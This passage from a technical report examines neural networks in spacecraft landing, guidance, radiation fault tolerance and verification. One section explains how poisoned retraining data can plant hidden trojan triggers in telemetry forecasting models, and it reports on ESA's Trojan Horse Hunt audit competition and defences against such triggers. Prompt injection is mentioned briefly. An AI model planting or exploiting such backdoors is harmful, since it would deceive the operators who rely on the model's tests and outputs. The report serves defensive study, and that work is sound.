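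In one example, the learned controller braked early, which kept the lander high with a wide view while it searched for safe ground. With fixed guidance, the lander came down sooner, observed less of the ground and failed to find a large safe area. An engineer could also write a rule for when to brake early, but it would have to weigh the fuel burned now against what the lander might observe later.

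A more complex version with a memory of earlier maps scored 88.3%, worse than the single-choice lander. Iiyama and colleagues suspect that its training settled on saving fuel at the expense of other goals.

The controller still depended on conventional hazard detection. The team could not train a working controller on raw elevation maps, so they gave it safety probabilities from the ALHAT algorithm instead. The simulation also gave it the lander's exact position and speed, and treated the lander as a single point, which cannot tip over. Even with these simplifications, the controller missed its chosen targets by 2.5 metres on average, compared with 5 millimetres for the single-choice lander. A miss that large could be serious if the safe patch is only a little larger than the lander.

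### Craters, stereo maps and rovers

Learned vision may be easier to trust when its output goes through a further check. *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) applies neural networks to map-based navigation. In such systems, a network finds craters in an image, and ordinary geometry matches them to a catalogue to calculate the lander's position. Song, Rondao and Aouf (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Spacecraft Relative Navigation Methods*, call such methods indirect, because the network only processes the image and another method calculates the answer. If the network mistakes a shadow for a crater, the false crater probably won't fit the pattern of its neighbours, and the software can ignore it. When a network misses a boulder, there is no similar mismatch to reveal the error.

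Other researchers are working on the terrain maps. *Adapting Stereo Vision From Objects To 3D Lunar Surface Reconstruction* (2025) introduces a dataset for adapting stereo methods from everyday objects to the Moon's surface. *A Stochastic Approach to Terrain Maps for Safe Lunar Landing* (2025) includes uncertainty in the terrain map. An error estimate in centimetres has a practical advantage over a network's entropy because engineers can check it against a survey of real ground.

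In August 2026, NASA flew a newer landing system, the Safe and Precise Landing – Integrated Capabilities Evolution system (SPLICE), on a drone, according to NASA's *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (2026). Iiyama and colleagues report that SPLICE's hazard-detection software builds directly on ALHAT's, so its tests mainly add to the evidence for the conventional approach.

Learned obstacle detection is useful for rovers because an elevation map doesn't show how firm the ground is. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil on Mars in 2009. A network can learn to tell sand from bedrock by appearance, and NASA's AI4Mars project asked volunteers to label these and other kinds of terrain in rover images for training data. Unlike a lander during descent, a rover can stop, take another picture and wait for help from Earth, so the same network would need much less evidence that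 it works before being used on a rover.

### How often would the chosen site be hazardous?

Suppose 5% of candidate landing sites contain a hazard. A network misses 2% of the hazardous sites and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. The shares of all sites that it accepts are:

hazardous and accepted = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

safe and accepted = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

An accepted site is therefore hazardous 0.001 / 0.856 = 0.12% of the time, or about once in 860 landings. If the Sun is low and long shadows raise the miss rate to 20%, this rises to 0.010 / 0.865 = 1.2%, or about once in 87 landings. The network's output may not show that the miss rate has risen.

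Wrongly rejecting safe sites matters much less than missing hazardous ones. With a 2% miss rate, an accepted site would be hazardous only 0.21% of the time even if the network rejected half of the safe sites instead of a tenth.

The share of accepted landing sites that are hazardous depends on the terrain as well as the network. The accuracy figures from Tomita and colleagues imply that about three-quarters of their test ground was hazardous. On such ground, if a network missed 2% of hazardous sites and rejected 10% of safe ones, 6% of the sites it accepted would be hazardous. If it missed 20%, the figure would be 40%. A safety requirement that sets a miss rate is therefore incomplete unless it also states how rough the ground may be.

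The calculation assumes that the lander picks at random from the accepted sites. A real lander would probably pick the one with the highest score. This is safer if the scores are reliable, but it can be more dangerous if the network gives high scores to one kind of unsafe ground. For example, a camera-based network might give a crater floor in deep shadow a very high score because it looks smooth, and the lander would then choose it.

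Engineers would need to test such a network on about 150 hazardous sites without a miss to support a miss rate below 2%, by the same arithmetic as for fault detectors. They would need another 150 sites for each type of lighting in which the miss rate might differ.

### From simulated terrain to real ground

Few real descent images exist, so developers train mostly on simulated terrain. Song and colleagues list the scarcity of labelled space images among the main problems for learned navigation, along with strong shadows, extreme contrast and doubts about reliability. Iiyama and colleagues generated artificial terrain because the lunar elevation data they considered had only one height every 50 metres or so. They placed boulders using a model developed for Mars, with adjusted settings. If the Moon has more rocks of a certain size than the model assumes, or if its rocks are arranged differently,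 tests on more terrain from the same generator will not reveal the error.

Laboratory images can fill part of the gap. NASA's POLAR dataset, for example, contains stereo photographs of artificial lunar ground lit as it would be near the Moon's poles. Real landings will provide better evidence, and ESA's *LandCam-X* describes a camera due to fly on Griffin-1 to collect it. The camera will take pictures throughout the descent while the lander records its position, speed and orientation. Engineers can then recreate the descent and test their software on it, although the data will cover only one landing.

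The choice of sensor affects the size of the gap. A lidar supplies its own light, so low sun should affect a network that uses lidar maps far less than one that uses camera images. But both sensors need a clear view of the ground. In *Landing is only the beginning* (2026), Kelso, a former Space Shuttle flight director, warns that dust raised by the lander's exhaust can make some measurements unreliable in the last tens of metres. Kelso also argues that two sensors with the same weakness may provide little backup. A camera and a lidar looking through the same dust cloud are an example.

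Engineers also find it hard to specify what a camera-based network should detect. They can require a lander to avoid any rock taller than 30 centimetres, and software can check this directly on a sufficiently detailed elevation map. In an image, the same rock has no fixed appearance. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, the rock is about three pixels wide. Its shadow is also about three pixels long when the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, but about 34 pixels long at 5 degrees. Engineers have no agreed definition of "rock" in pixels that covers all these cases, which makes it difficult to prove anything about such a network.

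Uncertainty estimates help most where the network has some sign of difficulty. In the 2021 study, uncertainty was highest along the borders between safe and unsafe ground, where mistakes are likely and a lander shouldn't be aiming anyway. The estimates are less convincing as a warning that conditions have changed. When the noise rose from 1.67 to 7 centimetres, the network became less certain, but the share of cells it kept fell only from 64% to 58%, and the hazardous share of the ground it accepted rose from 5.1% to 9.1%.

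Monte Carlo dropout also cannot detect a mistake that all eight runs share. If all eight classify a shadow as flat ground, the entropy is low and the cell passes. Tomita and colleagues tested their method on added noise and missing readings, but not on a different kind of terrain, where shared mistakes seem more likely.

Even an accurate warning helps only if the lander can act on it. A lander that has rejected every cell as uncertain must still come down somewhere. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether it should take the least uncertain site, use fuel to look again, or fall back on a map made before launch. The last two options are lost as the fuel runs down and the dust rises.

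## Can a neural network steer the landing?

In simulation, a neural network can bring a lander down within a few metres of its target at about 1 metre per second. One network did this in 10,000 simulated landings without a crash. A more recent network missed its landing criteria in 8 to 19 of every 100 landings. These networks do the job of guidance software, which decides several times a second how hard to fire the engines and in which direction once the lander has a site to aim for.

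### From position and speed to thrust

A guidance network takes the lander's estimated state and returns an engine command. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, describe a typical one from ESA. It has seven inputs: three for position, three for velocity and one for mass. Its four outputs are the throttle setting and the three components of the thrust direction. Between them are three layers of 32 units, so the number of adjustable weights is

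(7 + 1) × 32 + (32 + 1) × 32 + (32 + 1) × 32 + (32 + 1) × 4 = 2,500

where each "+ 1" is a constant that a unit adds to its inputs. One run takes 2,400 multiplications. A 200 MHz CubeSat processor would need about 12 microseconds at one multiplication per clock cycle. A network that also controls the lander's tilt needs its attitude and rotation rate as further inputs.

*Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) explains why a neural network can steer the landing. Under mild conditions, each state has exactly one best command, so the network has a definite function to learn.

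Conventional guidance either follows a formula or solves an optimisation problem on board. The formula that Iiyama and colleagues adjusted with a learned controller is quick to compute, but it gives the lowest-energy path only if thrust is unlimited and nothing is in the way. Optimisation can account for these limits, but it may be slow. Wang (2026), in *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization*, notes that some solvers fail if they start from a poor guess, and others take an unpredictable number of steps. For certain landing problems, engineers can rewrite the equations in a convex form, which guarantees a solution within a known number of steps. More complicated problems usually need repeated approximations, which make the running time unpredictable again, whereas a network always takes the same time.

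In many missions, planners on the ground compute the best path and the spacecraft only follows it. In *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control*, Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023) argue that a network could optimise the path on board by returning the best command for wherever the spacecraft actually is.

### Copying optimal landings

Such a network can learn by imitating optimal trajectories. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Trends in Spacecraft Guidance Dynamics and Control* (2018) describes early landing studies by Sánchez-Sánchez and colleagues. Izzo's group later proposed the name "guidance and control networks".

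Training needs many examples, and solving each landing separately would be slow, so Holt and colleagues solve one landing and derive the rest from it. The solution includes costates, extra variables that measure how much a small change in position, velocity or mass would change the quantity being minimized. They alter the final costates slightly and run the equations backward from the landing site. Each run gives another optimal trajectory with a different starting point. For a landing on comet 67P, they generated 240,000 trajectories and sampled each at 100 points, which gave 24 million pairs of states and commands.

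The network then learns to reduce

loss = (throttle error)² + 1 − cos(angle between the two thrust directions)

averaged over the examples. A perfect copy scores zero, and a thrust direction that is off by 10 degrees adds about 0.015.

A low loss doesn't guarantee an accurate landing. The most fuel-efficient landing often switches the engine abruptly between off and full thrust, and a smooth network can only approximate that switch. *Closing the gap* (2024) tests this problem on a landing on the asteroid Psyche and adds another optimisation stage to reduce the final miss.

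### Learning from a reward

The other method is reinforcement learning, which needs no example landings. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, trained a network to land a simulated 2,000 kg spacecraft on Mars. Six degrees of freedom means the lander can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. The lander starts about 2.3 km up, descending at 70 to 90 metres per second, and the network sets the thrust of its four engines every 0.2 seconds.

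Random engine commands almost never produce a soft landing, so a reward for landing alone would give the network nothing to learn from. Gaudet and colleagues therefore also reward it at every step for staying close to a target velocity. This velocity points at the landing site, and its size is

target speed = v₀ × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

Here v₀ is the lander's initial speed, t is its distance from the target divided by its speed, and τ is 20 seconds for most of the descent. If the lander starts at 90 metres per second, its target speed is 57 metres per second when t is 20 seconds and 20 metres per second when t is 5 seconds. The lander descends vertically for the last 15 metres.

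The network loses points for thrust and for velocity error. It loses 100 if the lander tips past about 80 degrees, which also ends the run, and gains 10 for an upright landing within 5 metres of the target at under 2 metres per second. It also gains 0.01 points for each step the run continues. Without this, the network would lose points on nearly every step and could improve its total by tipping the lander over early.

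After 300,000 training landings, Gaudet and colleagues ran 10,000 tests. The average vertical speed at touchdown was 0.93 metres per second and the highest was 1.32. The largest sideways miss was 5.2 metres, so at least one landing fell outside their 5-metre limit.

The network used more fuel than a conventional formula, averaging 291 kg compared with 279 kg. On one trajectory, the network used 290 kg, while an optimiser found a path that needed 250 kg. The formula had an easier task, because its simulation ignored rotation, but a network trained without rotation also used 291 kg. Gaudet and colleagues attribute the extra fuel to their target-velocity rule. Lu and colleagues found limited evidence in later landing and rover studies that learned controllers consistently save fuel.

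### A reward that favours crashing

Suppose a crash costs 1,000 points and each kilogram of fuel costs one. A cautious controller uses 290 kg and never crashes. A riskier one uses 285 kg and crashes once in 1,000 landings. Their average costs are:

cautious = 290

risky = 285 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 286

Training would favour the risky controller, and would continue to do so until it crashed more than once in 200 landings.

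A larger crash penalty has an effect only if crashes occur during training. To outweigh a saving of 5 kg of fuel, the penalty for a one-in-a-million crash would have to exceed 5 million points, yet there is a 74% chance that such a crash never happens in 300,000 training landings. Even a one-in-1,000 crash is easy to miss. Gaudet and colleagues updated their network after every 120 landings, and about 89% of such batches would contain no crash, so the risky controller would score 5 points better in them.

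Lu and colleagues describe another approach, conditional value at risk, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. If training scored only the worst 1% of each controller's landings, a tenth of the risky controller's scored landings would be crashes. Its cost would rise to 285 + 100 = 385, and training would favor the cautious controller. With a crash rate of one in a million, however, the cost would be only 285.1, and training would favor the risky controller again. A limit on average cost has a similar weakness because it still permits violations in individual landings.

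Engineers could also stop rewarding fuel savings once the lander has an adequate reserve, since fuel left after touchdown is often of little use. That removes the incentive in this example, but other terms in the reward can create similar incentives.

### What the newer networks achieved

In 2025, Holt and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same landings. Without disturbances, the imitation network used 14.6 kg of fuel on the asteroid Psyche, close to the optimum of 13.9 kg. The reinforcement-learning network used 18.9 kg, but it arrived slightly closer to the target and at a lower speed. On the comet 67P, reinforcement learning found a different route that used 0.18 kg of fuel, less than the 0.215 kg used by the solution that had supplied the imitation examples. The imitation network missed the comet target by 102 metres.

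The team then ran each network 200 times with each of four kinds of disturbance. The table gives the share of runs that ended within tolerance.

| Disturbance | Psyche, imitation | Psyche, reinforcement | 67P, imitation | 67P, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting state | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed thrust | 64.5% | 92.5% | 19% | 96% |
| Navigation error | 82% | 100% | 0% | 74.5% |
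| Thrust error | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning was more robust, but a Psyche run counted as a success if it came within 2 km of the target and 25 metres per second of the target velocity, so another controller would have to finish the landing. The 67P tolerances were much stricter, at 5 metres and 0.05 metres per second. Navigation errors in that test were as large as 0.1 metres per second, twice the velocity tolerance, which made it very demanding.

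The comparison also partly reflects how each network was trained. The reinforcement-learning networks were trained with varied starting states and random changes to their commands. The imitation networks were trained only on optimal paths, and navigation errors pushed the 67P network well outside its training data. Training the imitation networks on more varied examples might close some of the gap.

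Other recent networks have performed well on simplified problems. In *Tiny Recursive Control* (2025), a network guides a lander from altitudes of 1,500 to 2,500 metres to a pad, with a touchdown speed limit of 1 metre per second. Wang's network is trained without examples or a reward, by penalising any path that breaks the equations of motion or the conditions for an optimal landing. In six comparisons with a conventional solver, its flight times were within 2.4% of the solver's and its final masses within about 10 kg. Wang also checked how well the planned paths obeyed the equations from 80 random starting states, but these checks did not test how the lander would cope with sensor or engine errors.

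*DreamLander* (Nehma, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller on landings predicted by a "world model", a network that learns how the lander moves. The 15-tonne lunar lander starts only 130 to 150 metres up and has to touch down within 2 metres of its target at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The paper lists 92 successes in 100 tests but gives the success rate as 98%. When the team moved the target about 11 metres, 81 of 100 landings succeeded, 12 were too fast and 7 crashed.

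The network had learned to descend almost to the surface and then slide sideways toward the target, which brought it into contact with uneven ground. Nehma and colleagues expect to fix this by adjusting the reward, which gives 20 points for landing, 50 for landing upright and −10 for crashing. On those figures alone, a controller that could land safely but tilted would lose nothing, on average, by accepting a 50% risk of a crash for an upright landing:

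0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 20

The break-even risk is even higher if an upright landing earns both bonuses.

The simulation also keeps the lander's mass constant. That probably matters little here, since 40 seconds of hovering would burn roughly 2% of the mass with a typical engine. It would matter in the Mars descent, where the lander burns about 15%.

### How much can simulated landings show?

If a network lands 10,000 times in a simulator without a crash, engineers can be 95% confident that its crash rate in that simulator is below about one in 3,300. Average landing errors are a poor guide to such rare failures, but more runs can reveal them. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 landings without a crash. That many runs is practical for a small, fast network, and Gaudet and colleagues used the same number for training.

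The harder problem, as with simulated terrain, is that the result applies only to the simulator. Gaudet and colleagues tested random forces on the lander and a mass up to 5% higher or lower than expected, but their published tests do not include a failed engine or a faulty altimeter. Altimeter and rangefinder trouble contributed to the failures of Athena and Resilience in 2025. Developers can train a network to handle faults they anticipate. According to Lu and colleagues, a later network from Gaudet's group keeps a memory of recent observations and can adapt to engine failure.

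Guidance errors can also build up. A velocity error of 0.1 metres per second, left uncorrected for a minute, moves the lander 6 metres off course. The network then receives a slightly different state and returns a different command, which changes the next state too. At five commands a second, this happens 300 times a minute. Good feedback shrinks the error, but the network may increase it if the lander drifts away from the states used in training. Engineers therefore have to simulate whole landings rather than just compare the network's commands with a list of correct ones.

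### Is a small network easier to check?

The smallest guidance networks are far easier to analyse than the networks that look for rocks in images, as supporters of learned guidance can point out. Position, speed and mass have units, so engineers can write a requirement such as "descend at less than 3 metres per second below 10 metres" and check it directly. Trying 100 values of each of the ESA network's seven inputs would give 10¹⁴ combinations, which a graphics processor performing 50 trillion operations a second could run in under three hours. For an elevation map of 10,000 cells, even two values per cell would give far too many combinations to test.

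The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Checking the Mars network, which has at least 11 inputs, on the same grid would take more than 30,000 years. DreamLander's controller and world model together have about 23 million weights, roughly 9,000 times as many as the ESA network. DreamLander's commands also depend on a memory of earlier observations, so engineers can't check the controller by looking at the current state alone.

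Even a complete grid leaves gaps between the tested points, and only a mathematical proof can cover them. The check also assumes that the inputs are correct. If a faulty altimeter reads 50 metres when the lander is at 10, the network may return the right command for 50 metres, causing the lander to hit the ground too fast.

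## Can radiation or tampered data break a model that passed its tests?

Yes, because a test result applies only to the weights and hardware that engineers tested, and both can change afterwards. Radiation can alter weights in memory, and engineers change them when they compress a model for flight or retrain it on new telemetry. An attacker who can alter that telemetry can plant behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

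### How a particle changes a weight

A memory cell stores a bit as one of two electrical states. When a charged particle such as a proton passes through the chip, it knocks electrons loose along its path. If the cell collects enough of the freed charge, it switches state, so a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. The cell still works, and writing the correct value back fixes the error, but until then the network computes with a wrong number.

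The damage depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, which represents

2^(126 − 127) = 0.5

Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the stored exponent:

2^(254 − 127) = 1.7 × 10³⁸

A single weight this large can outweigh every other number in its layer. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by only about 0.00000006.

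Many flight models instead store weights as 8-bit integers. The number 5 is 00000101 in binary, and the first bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives 5 − 128 = −123. If each step represents 0.1, the weight changes from 0.5 to −12.3. This error is serious, but compression limits the damage because a single flip can't change a weight by more than 128 steps.

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) uses an illustrative rate for low Earth orbit of one upset, or flipped bit, per million bits per day. If weights were stored as 32-bit numbers in unprotected memory, the 2,500 weights of ESA's small guidance network would have about one flip every 12 days at that rate. The chance of any flip during a ten-minute descent would be about one in 1,800. DreamLander's 23 million weights would have about 740 flips a day.

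### Wrong answers from a system that looks healthy

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (September 2026) reports a proton-beam test of an unprotected neural-network accelerator. The accelerator ran a small image classifier on a commercial chip, with inputs drawn from ten test images. Twice it returned wrong classes without interrupting service. In the longer episode, it gave 39 consecutive inputs a class that none of the ten images belonged to. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual.

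An error that persists like this can defeat the usual confirmation check. The Astrone KI fault detector, for example, starts a recovery after 27 fault outputs in a row, so if its output stuck at "fault" for 39 inputs, the spacecraft would recover unnecessarily. An output stuck at "healthy" could hide a real fault for just as long. Engineers could look for such errors by regularly giving the network an input with a known answer, though this would miss damage that affects only other inputs.

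All nine failures in the experiment began while a 4 cm beam covered the processor, its external memory and other circuits on the board, and none began under a 2 cm beam centred on the processor. Hardening the accelerator alone may therefore not be enough. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) adds that radiation can also corrupt compiled code, drivers and the operating system's records.

Beam tests are realistic but reveal little about how an error spreads, because engineers can observe few of the signals inside a chip, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) explains. Engineers can instead use fault injection, in which a program corrupts chosen values and records the effect. This lets them follow an error from layer to layer, but only for the kinds of fault they thought to simulate.

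Fault injection has a longer history in neural-network research, where tools such as Ares and TensorFI simulated bit flips in software. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) applied the method to a satellite fault detector, replacing weights and layer outputs with zeros, random values or bit-flipped versions. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) exposed a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, to a neutron beam and related the results to simulated faults.

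### Four ways to limit the damage

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, commonly eight for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory controller flips it back. If two flip, the controller can detect the error but not correct it.

The controller therefore has to read and repair the memory regularly, before a second flip reaches the same word. With daily repairs and the illustrative rate above, two independent flips would land in the same word of the small guidance network less than once in 800 years. But one particle can also flip several neighbouring cells, which Ma and Bloom assume happens in a third of strikes. Chip designers reduce this problem by placing neighbouring cells in different words. Many small satellites use commercial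 memory with no error correction.

Redundant copies protect calculations as well as storage. Three circuits do the same work and a voter takes the majority answer. If each circuit independently gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs, at least two are wrong in about three runs per million. This takes more than three times the chip area and power. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) presents a satellite accelerator with a hybrid version of this redundancy, which engineers can switch on when they need the protection. Voting cannot correct errors that all three copies share. If they read the same corrupted weight, or if the network learned the wrong answer in training, the voter accepts the wrong answer because all three copies give it.

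Range checks cap the numbers that pass between layers at values typical of normal operation, so a weight of 10³⁸ can no longer dominate the result. They work best for classifiers, whose answer depends only on which output is largest. A guidance network, however, outputs an amount of thrust, which can be badly wrong while still within its normal range. In Ma and Bloom's tests on 8-bit networks that predict quantities, simple clipping removed only about 2% of the extra error that faults caused.

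Fault-aware training exposes the network to errors while it learns, so that it depends less on any single weight. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), a program picks a set number of bits across the network to corrupt before each run. The method covers only the circuits that do the arithmetic and assumes hardware protects the circuits that control them. A network trained this way may still fail if radiation makes the processor load the wrong layer.

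### A network that repairs its own weights

Ma and Bloom's self-healing network, from October 2026, needs no spare copy of its weights. During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights toward a combination of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. In use, the software fits those waves to each row and looks for weights that are far from the fit:

score = (weight − fitted value)² / (largest weight in the row)²

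It replaces a weight if the score is above about 0.35, meaning the gap is more than about 59% of the row's largest weight. The replacement comes from a second fit that leaves out the suspect weights. A similar step repairs the numbers that pass between layers.

All the faults were simulated bit flips, not the effects of a particle beam. Ma and Bloom tested small networks on six prediction tasks, none of which used spacecraft telemetry. The closest task was using a jet engine's sensor readings to predict how long the engine would last. The table shows what share of the weight bits had to be corrupted before the typical error rose by 5% or 50%, for the jet engine task and for predicting when boiling water stops cooling a heated tube.

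| Task and rise in error | Unprotected | Error-correcting memory | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine life, 5% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Engine life, 50% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Boiling limit, 5% | 0.063% | 0.19% | 0.22% |
| Boiling limit, 50% | 0.53% | 0.91% | 1.5% |

Across the six tasks, self-healing roughly doubled the damage a network could take before its error rose by 5%, while error-correcting memory gave a median gain of 1.6-fold. Without any faults, the self-healing networks were a median of 0.3% less accurate than ordinary ones, but on the boiling task the loss was 11.8%. That loss is larger than the 5% rise used in the table, but the table doesn't include it because it measures the rise from each network's own starting error.

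The method also takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic for a single input, even if the software repairs the weights only once every 256 runs. Ma and Bloom calculated this figure but did not test repeated repairs.

For most satellites, error-correcting memory still looks like the better choice. It did better than self-healing at low fault rates, and a satellite that reloads its weights from a clean copy every day would keep its fault rate very low. At one upset per million bits per day, about 0.0001% of the bits would be corrupt before each reload, roughly 1/600 of the level that raised the error by 5% on the most sensitive unprotected task. Self-healing makes more sense where radiation is intense or a clean copy is unavailable.

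The results also show little about the rare flips that do severe damage, which engineers responsible for a landing would need to know about. Each point is the median of 400 simulated cases, so a disastrous outcome in ten of them would barely affect it.

### Why the compressed model needs its own tests

Converting weights to 8-bit integers is called quantisation. In a simple version, the software divides each weight by a step size and rounds:

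step = largest weight / 127

stored integer = round(weight / step)

If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.503 rounds to 50 steps, or 0.50. If the layer also contains a weight of 12.7, the step grows to 0.1, and a weight of 0.04 rounds to zero. The model that flies therefore computes a slightly different function from the one developers trained. Redesigning the network to shrink it, as Goetze and colleagues did, changes that function further.

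Detection thresholds are especially sensitive to compression. The battery forecaster described earlier raises an alarm when its error passes 0.30 °C. If its output is an 8-bit number covering −20 °C to 60 °C, each step is 80/255 = 0.31 °C. Rounding alone can then put the forecast off by 0.16 °C, more than half the threshold. Engineers have to measure the compressed model's errors on healthy telemetry and reset the threshold. They also need to repeat the tests for each type of fault, because a small drop in the average score can hide a large drop for one type.

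A compressed controller has to repeat its complete simulated landings too, since small differences in its commands can build up.

Moving the model to flight hardware can change its outputs again. A different processor or compiler may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. For example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 because rounding drops the 1, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Engineers can run the model on the flight processor with a fixed set of inputs and compare its outputs with those of the compressed model on the ground. They can use the same runs to check whether the model meets its time and memory limits.

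Engineers also need to repeat the fault-injection tests, because each of the eight remaining bits carries more of the weight's value. PrioriFI, a study cited by Ma and Bloom, found that errors in the higher bits of quantised networks are often no more damaging than errors in the lower ones. Engineers who want to protect only the most important bits therefore have to measure which ones those are.

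### Hidden triggers in retrained models

Developers retrain telemetry models because a spacecraft's normal behaviour drifts, and each retraining gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the training data. The attacker can use this to plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the model give a false output whenever it appears. Security researchers call this a trojan or a backdoor. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost exactly like a clean one, so it still scores well on ordinary tests.

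ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt, a public competition held from May to August 2025, tested whether auditors could find such patterns. The models forecast three channels of ESA telemetry and used a design that the agency is considering for operations. Participants received 45 retrained models and a clean one for comparison. The organisers had hidden a short pattern in 44 of the retrained models, which each model would repeat in its forecast, and kept the remaining one as a control with no trigger. Participants had to reconstruct each pattern without seeing the altered training data.

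*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 217 teams. Teams were scored on the average error in their reconstruction of the trigger, as a fraction of the trigger's range, so a perfect reconstruction scored zero. The winner scored 0.044, and the next two teams scored 0.051 and 0.057. The organisers' own method scored 0.150, not much better than the 0.173 for submitting all zeros. Only half of the teams beat 0.173.

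The best reconstructions were close enough for an engineer to recognise the pattern. The winner even recovered most of a random, rapidly changing signal. But the third-placed team missed one trigger completely and badly underestimated the size of another, so a method with a good average score can still miss a trigger.

A real audit would be harder. The participants knew how long each trigger was and that the model would copy it, and nearly every model they examined had one. An auditor must first decide whether there is a trigger, and a single clean control is too few to estimate how often these methods would raise a false alarm. Some apparent triggers would also be harmless. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025), which describes the competition, notes that a model may have learned the normal response to a new sequence of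 commands. Participants were therefore asked to reconstruct the pattern so that spacecraft engineers could judge what it meant.

Audits also take time. The winning method took just over 13 hours to audit 45 models, or about 17 minutes each. At that pace, auditing the networks for the SMAP pilot's 700 channels would take more than eight days on the same hardware, longer than the three days between retrainings. The second-placed method was about 13 times faster and would take around 16 hours.

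Kotowski and colleagues describe a cycle of safe modes as the worst case. Suppose the flight software enters safe mode whenever a model forecasts that a battery will overheat, and the trigger resembles telemetry from a routine manoeuvre. The manoeuvre sets off a false forecast, and the spacecraft shuts down. Operators spend days recovering it, then resume the manoeuvre and set off the same forecast. They would probably suspect the battery before they suspected a model that had passed its tests. This cycle requires software that acts without an operator's approval. If the model only advises, the harm is mostly false warnings and confusion.

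### Protecting the data and the updates

The competition grew out of a project funded by the European Space Agency that also produced a catalogue of AI security risks in space. The agency's *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) summarises nine common risks, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and trojans, gives possible mitigations and links the risks to existing security standards. *PINEBERRY* (2025), by KP Labs, the Polish company that led the technical work, also names prompt injection (hiding instructions in a language model's input) and overreliance on AI. It recommends cleaning the training data, combining several models and monitoring models continuously.

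Each of these defenses has limits against a hidden trigger. Kotowski and colleagues warn that triggers are usually hard to spot in the data, even with anomaly-detection methods, so cleaning the data may miss them. Combining three models helps little if all three were trained on the same altered telemetry. Monitoring may catch the false output once the trigger appears, but by then the model is already in use.

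In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues ranked poisoning as the most serious threat across five uses of machine learning in satellites, including health monitoring. They scored the threats by combining published success rates with weights they chose by judgment, without attacking any satellites. The ranking held when they varied the weights, so it is more useful than the scores. In an earlier analysis, *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* (2024), Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data. Encrypting the radio link would not stop someone who already has access to the archive.

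Attackers can also falsify a model's inputs without changing the model. Weber and Franke warn that false sensor readings could hide a critical incident or set off an unnecessary response. A team at City St George's, University of London, worked with ESA on a detector for tampered images in camera-based navigation. ResearchPlus' *Protecting AI guided spacecraft from cyber threats* reports detection rates of 99.2% in simulation and 96.3% on real test images. In the simulation, one spacecraft uses a camera to approach another, so even a few undetected images could matter in the last metres.

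Shigol and colleagues recommend verifying where training data come from, checking the data before each retraining, and keeping simple rule-based software as a fallback. They also recommend repeating the risk assessment after any retraining or major software change. Operators should be able to trace and reverse every model update. Reversing an update removes a trigger only if the earlier model is clean, so operators would need to keep versions from before the tampering, which may have begun months before anyone noticed.

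## What has been proved mathematically about spacecraft neural networks?

Researchers have proved that a set of small neural networks will dock one simulated satellite with another from anywhere in a 22-metre square without breaking a speed limit. This is an example of formal verification, which shows mathematically that a system has a property for every input in a defined set. It is much harder to prove anything about larger networks, camera images or full landings.

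### What a proof needs

A proof about a network starts from its exact weights, a set of inputs, and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. For a lander, the set might be all inputs with an altitude below 10 metres and a descent speed above 3 metres per second, and the property might be that the throttle exceeds 50%.

That property concerns a single command. To prove that the lander touches down gently, engineers also need a model of its motion, which calculates the next state from the current state and command. Each command affects the network's next input, so the proof has to cover the network and the lander's motion together.

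A safety property states that something bad, such as a collision, never happens, while a liveness property states that something good, such as docking, eventually happens. Engineers need both because a satellite could avoid collisions by never moving, or reach its target by ramming it. A single recorded collision disproves safety, but no finite test can disprove liveness, because the satellite might still dock after the test ends.

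### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a network with two ReLU units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

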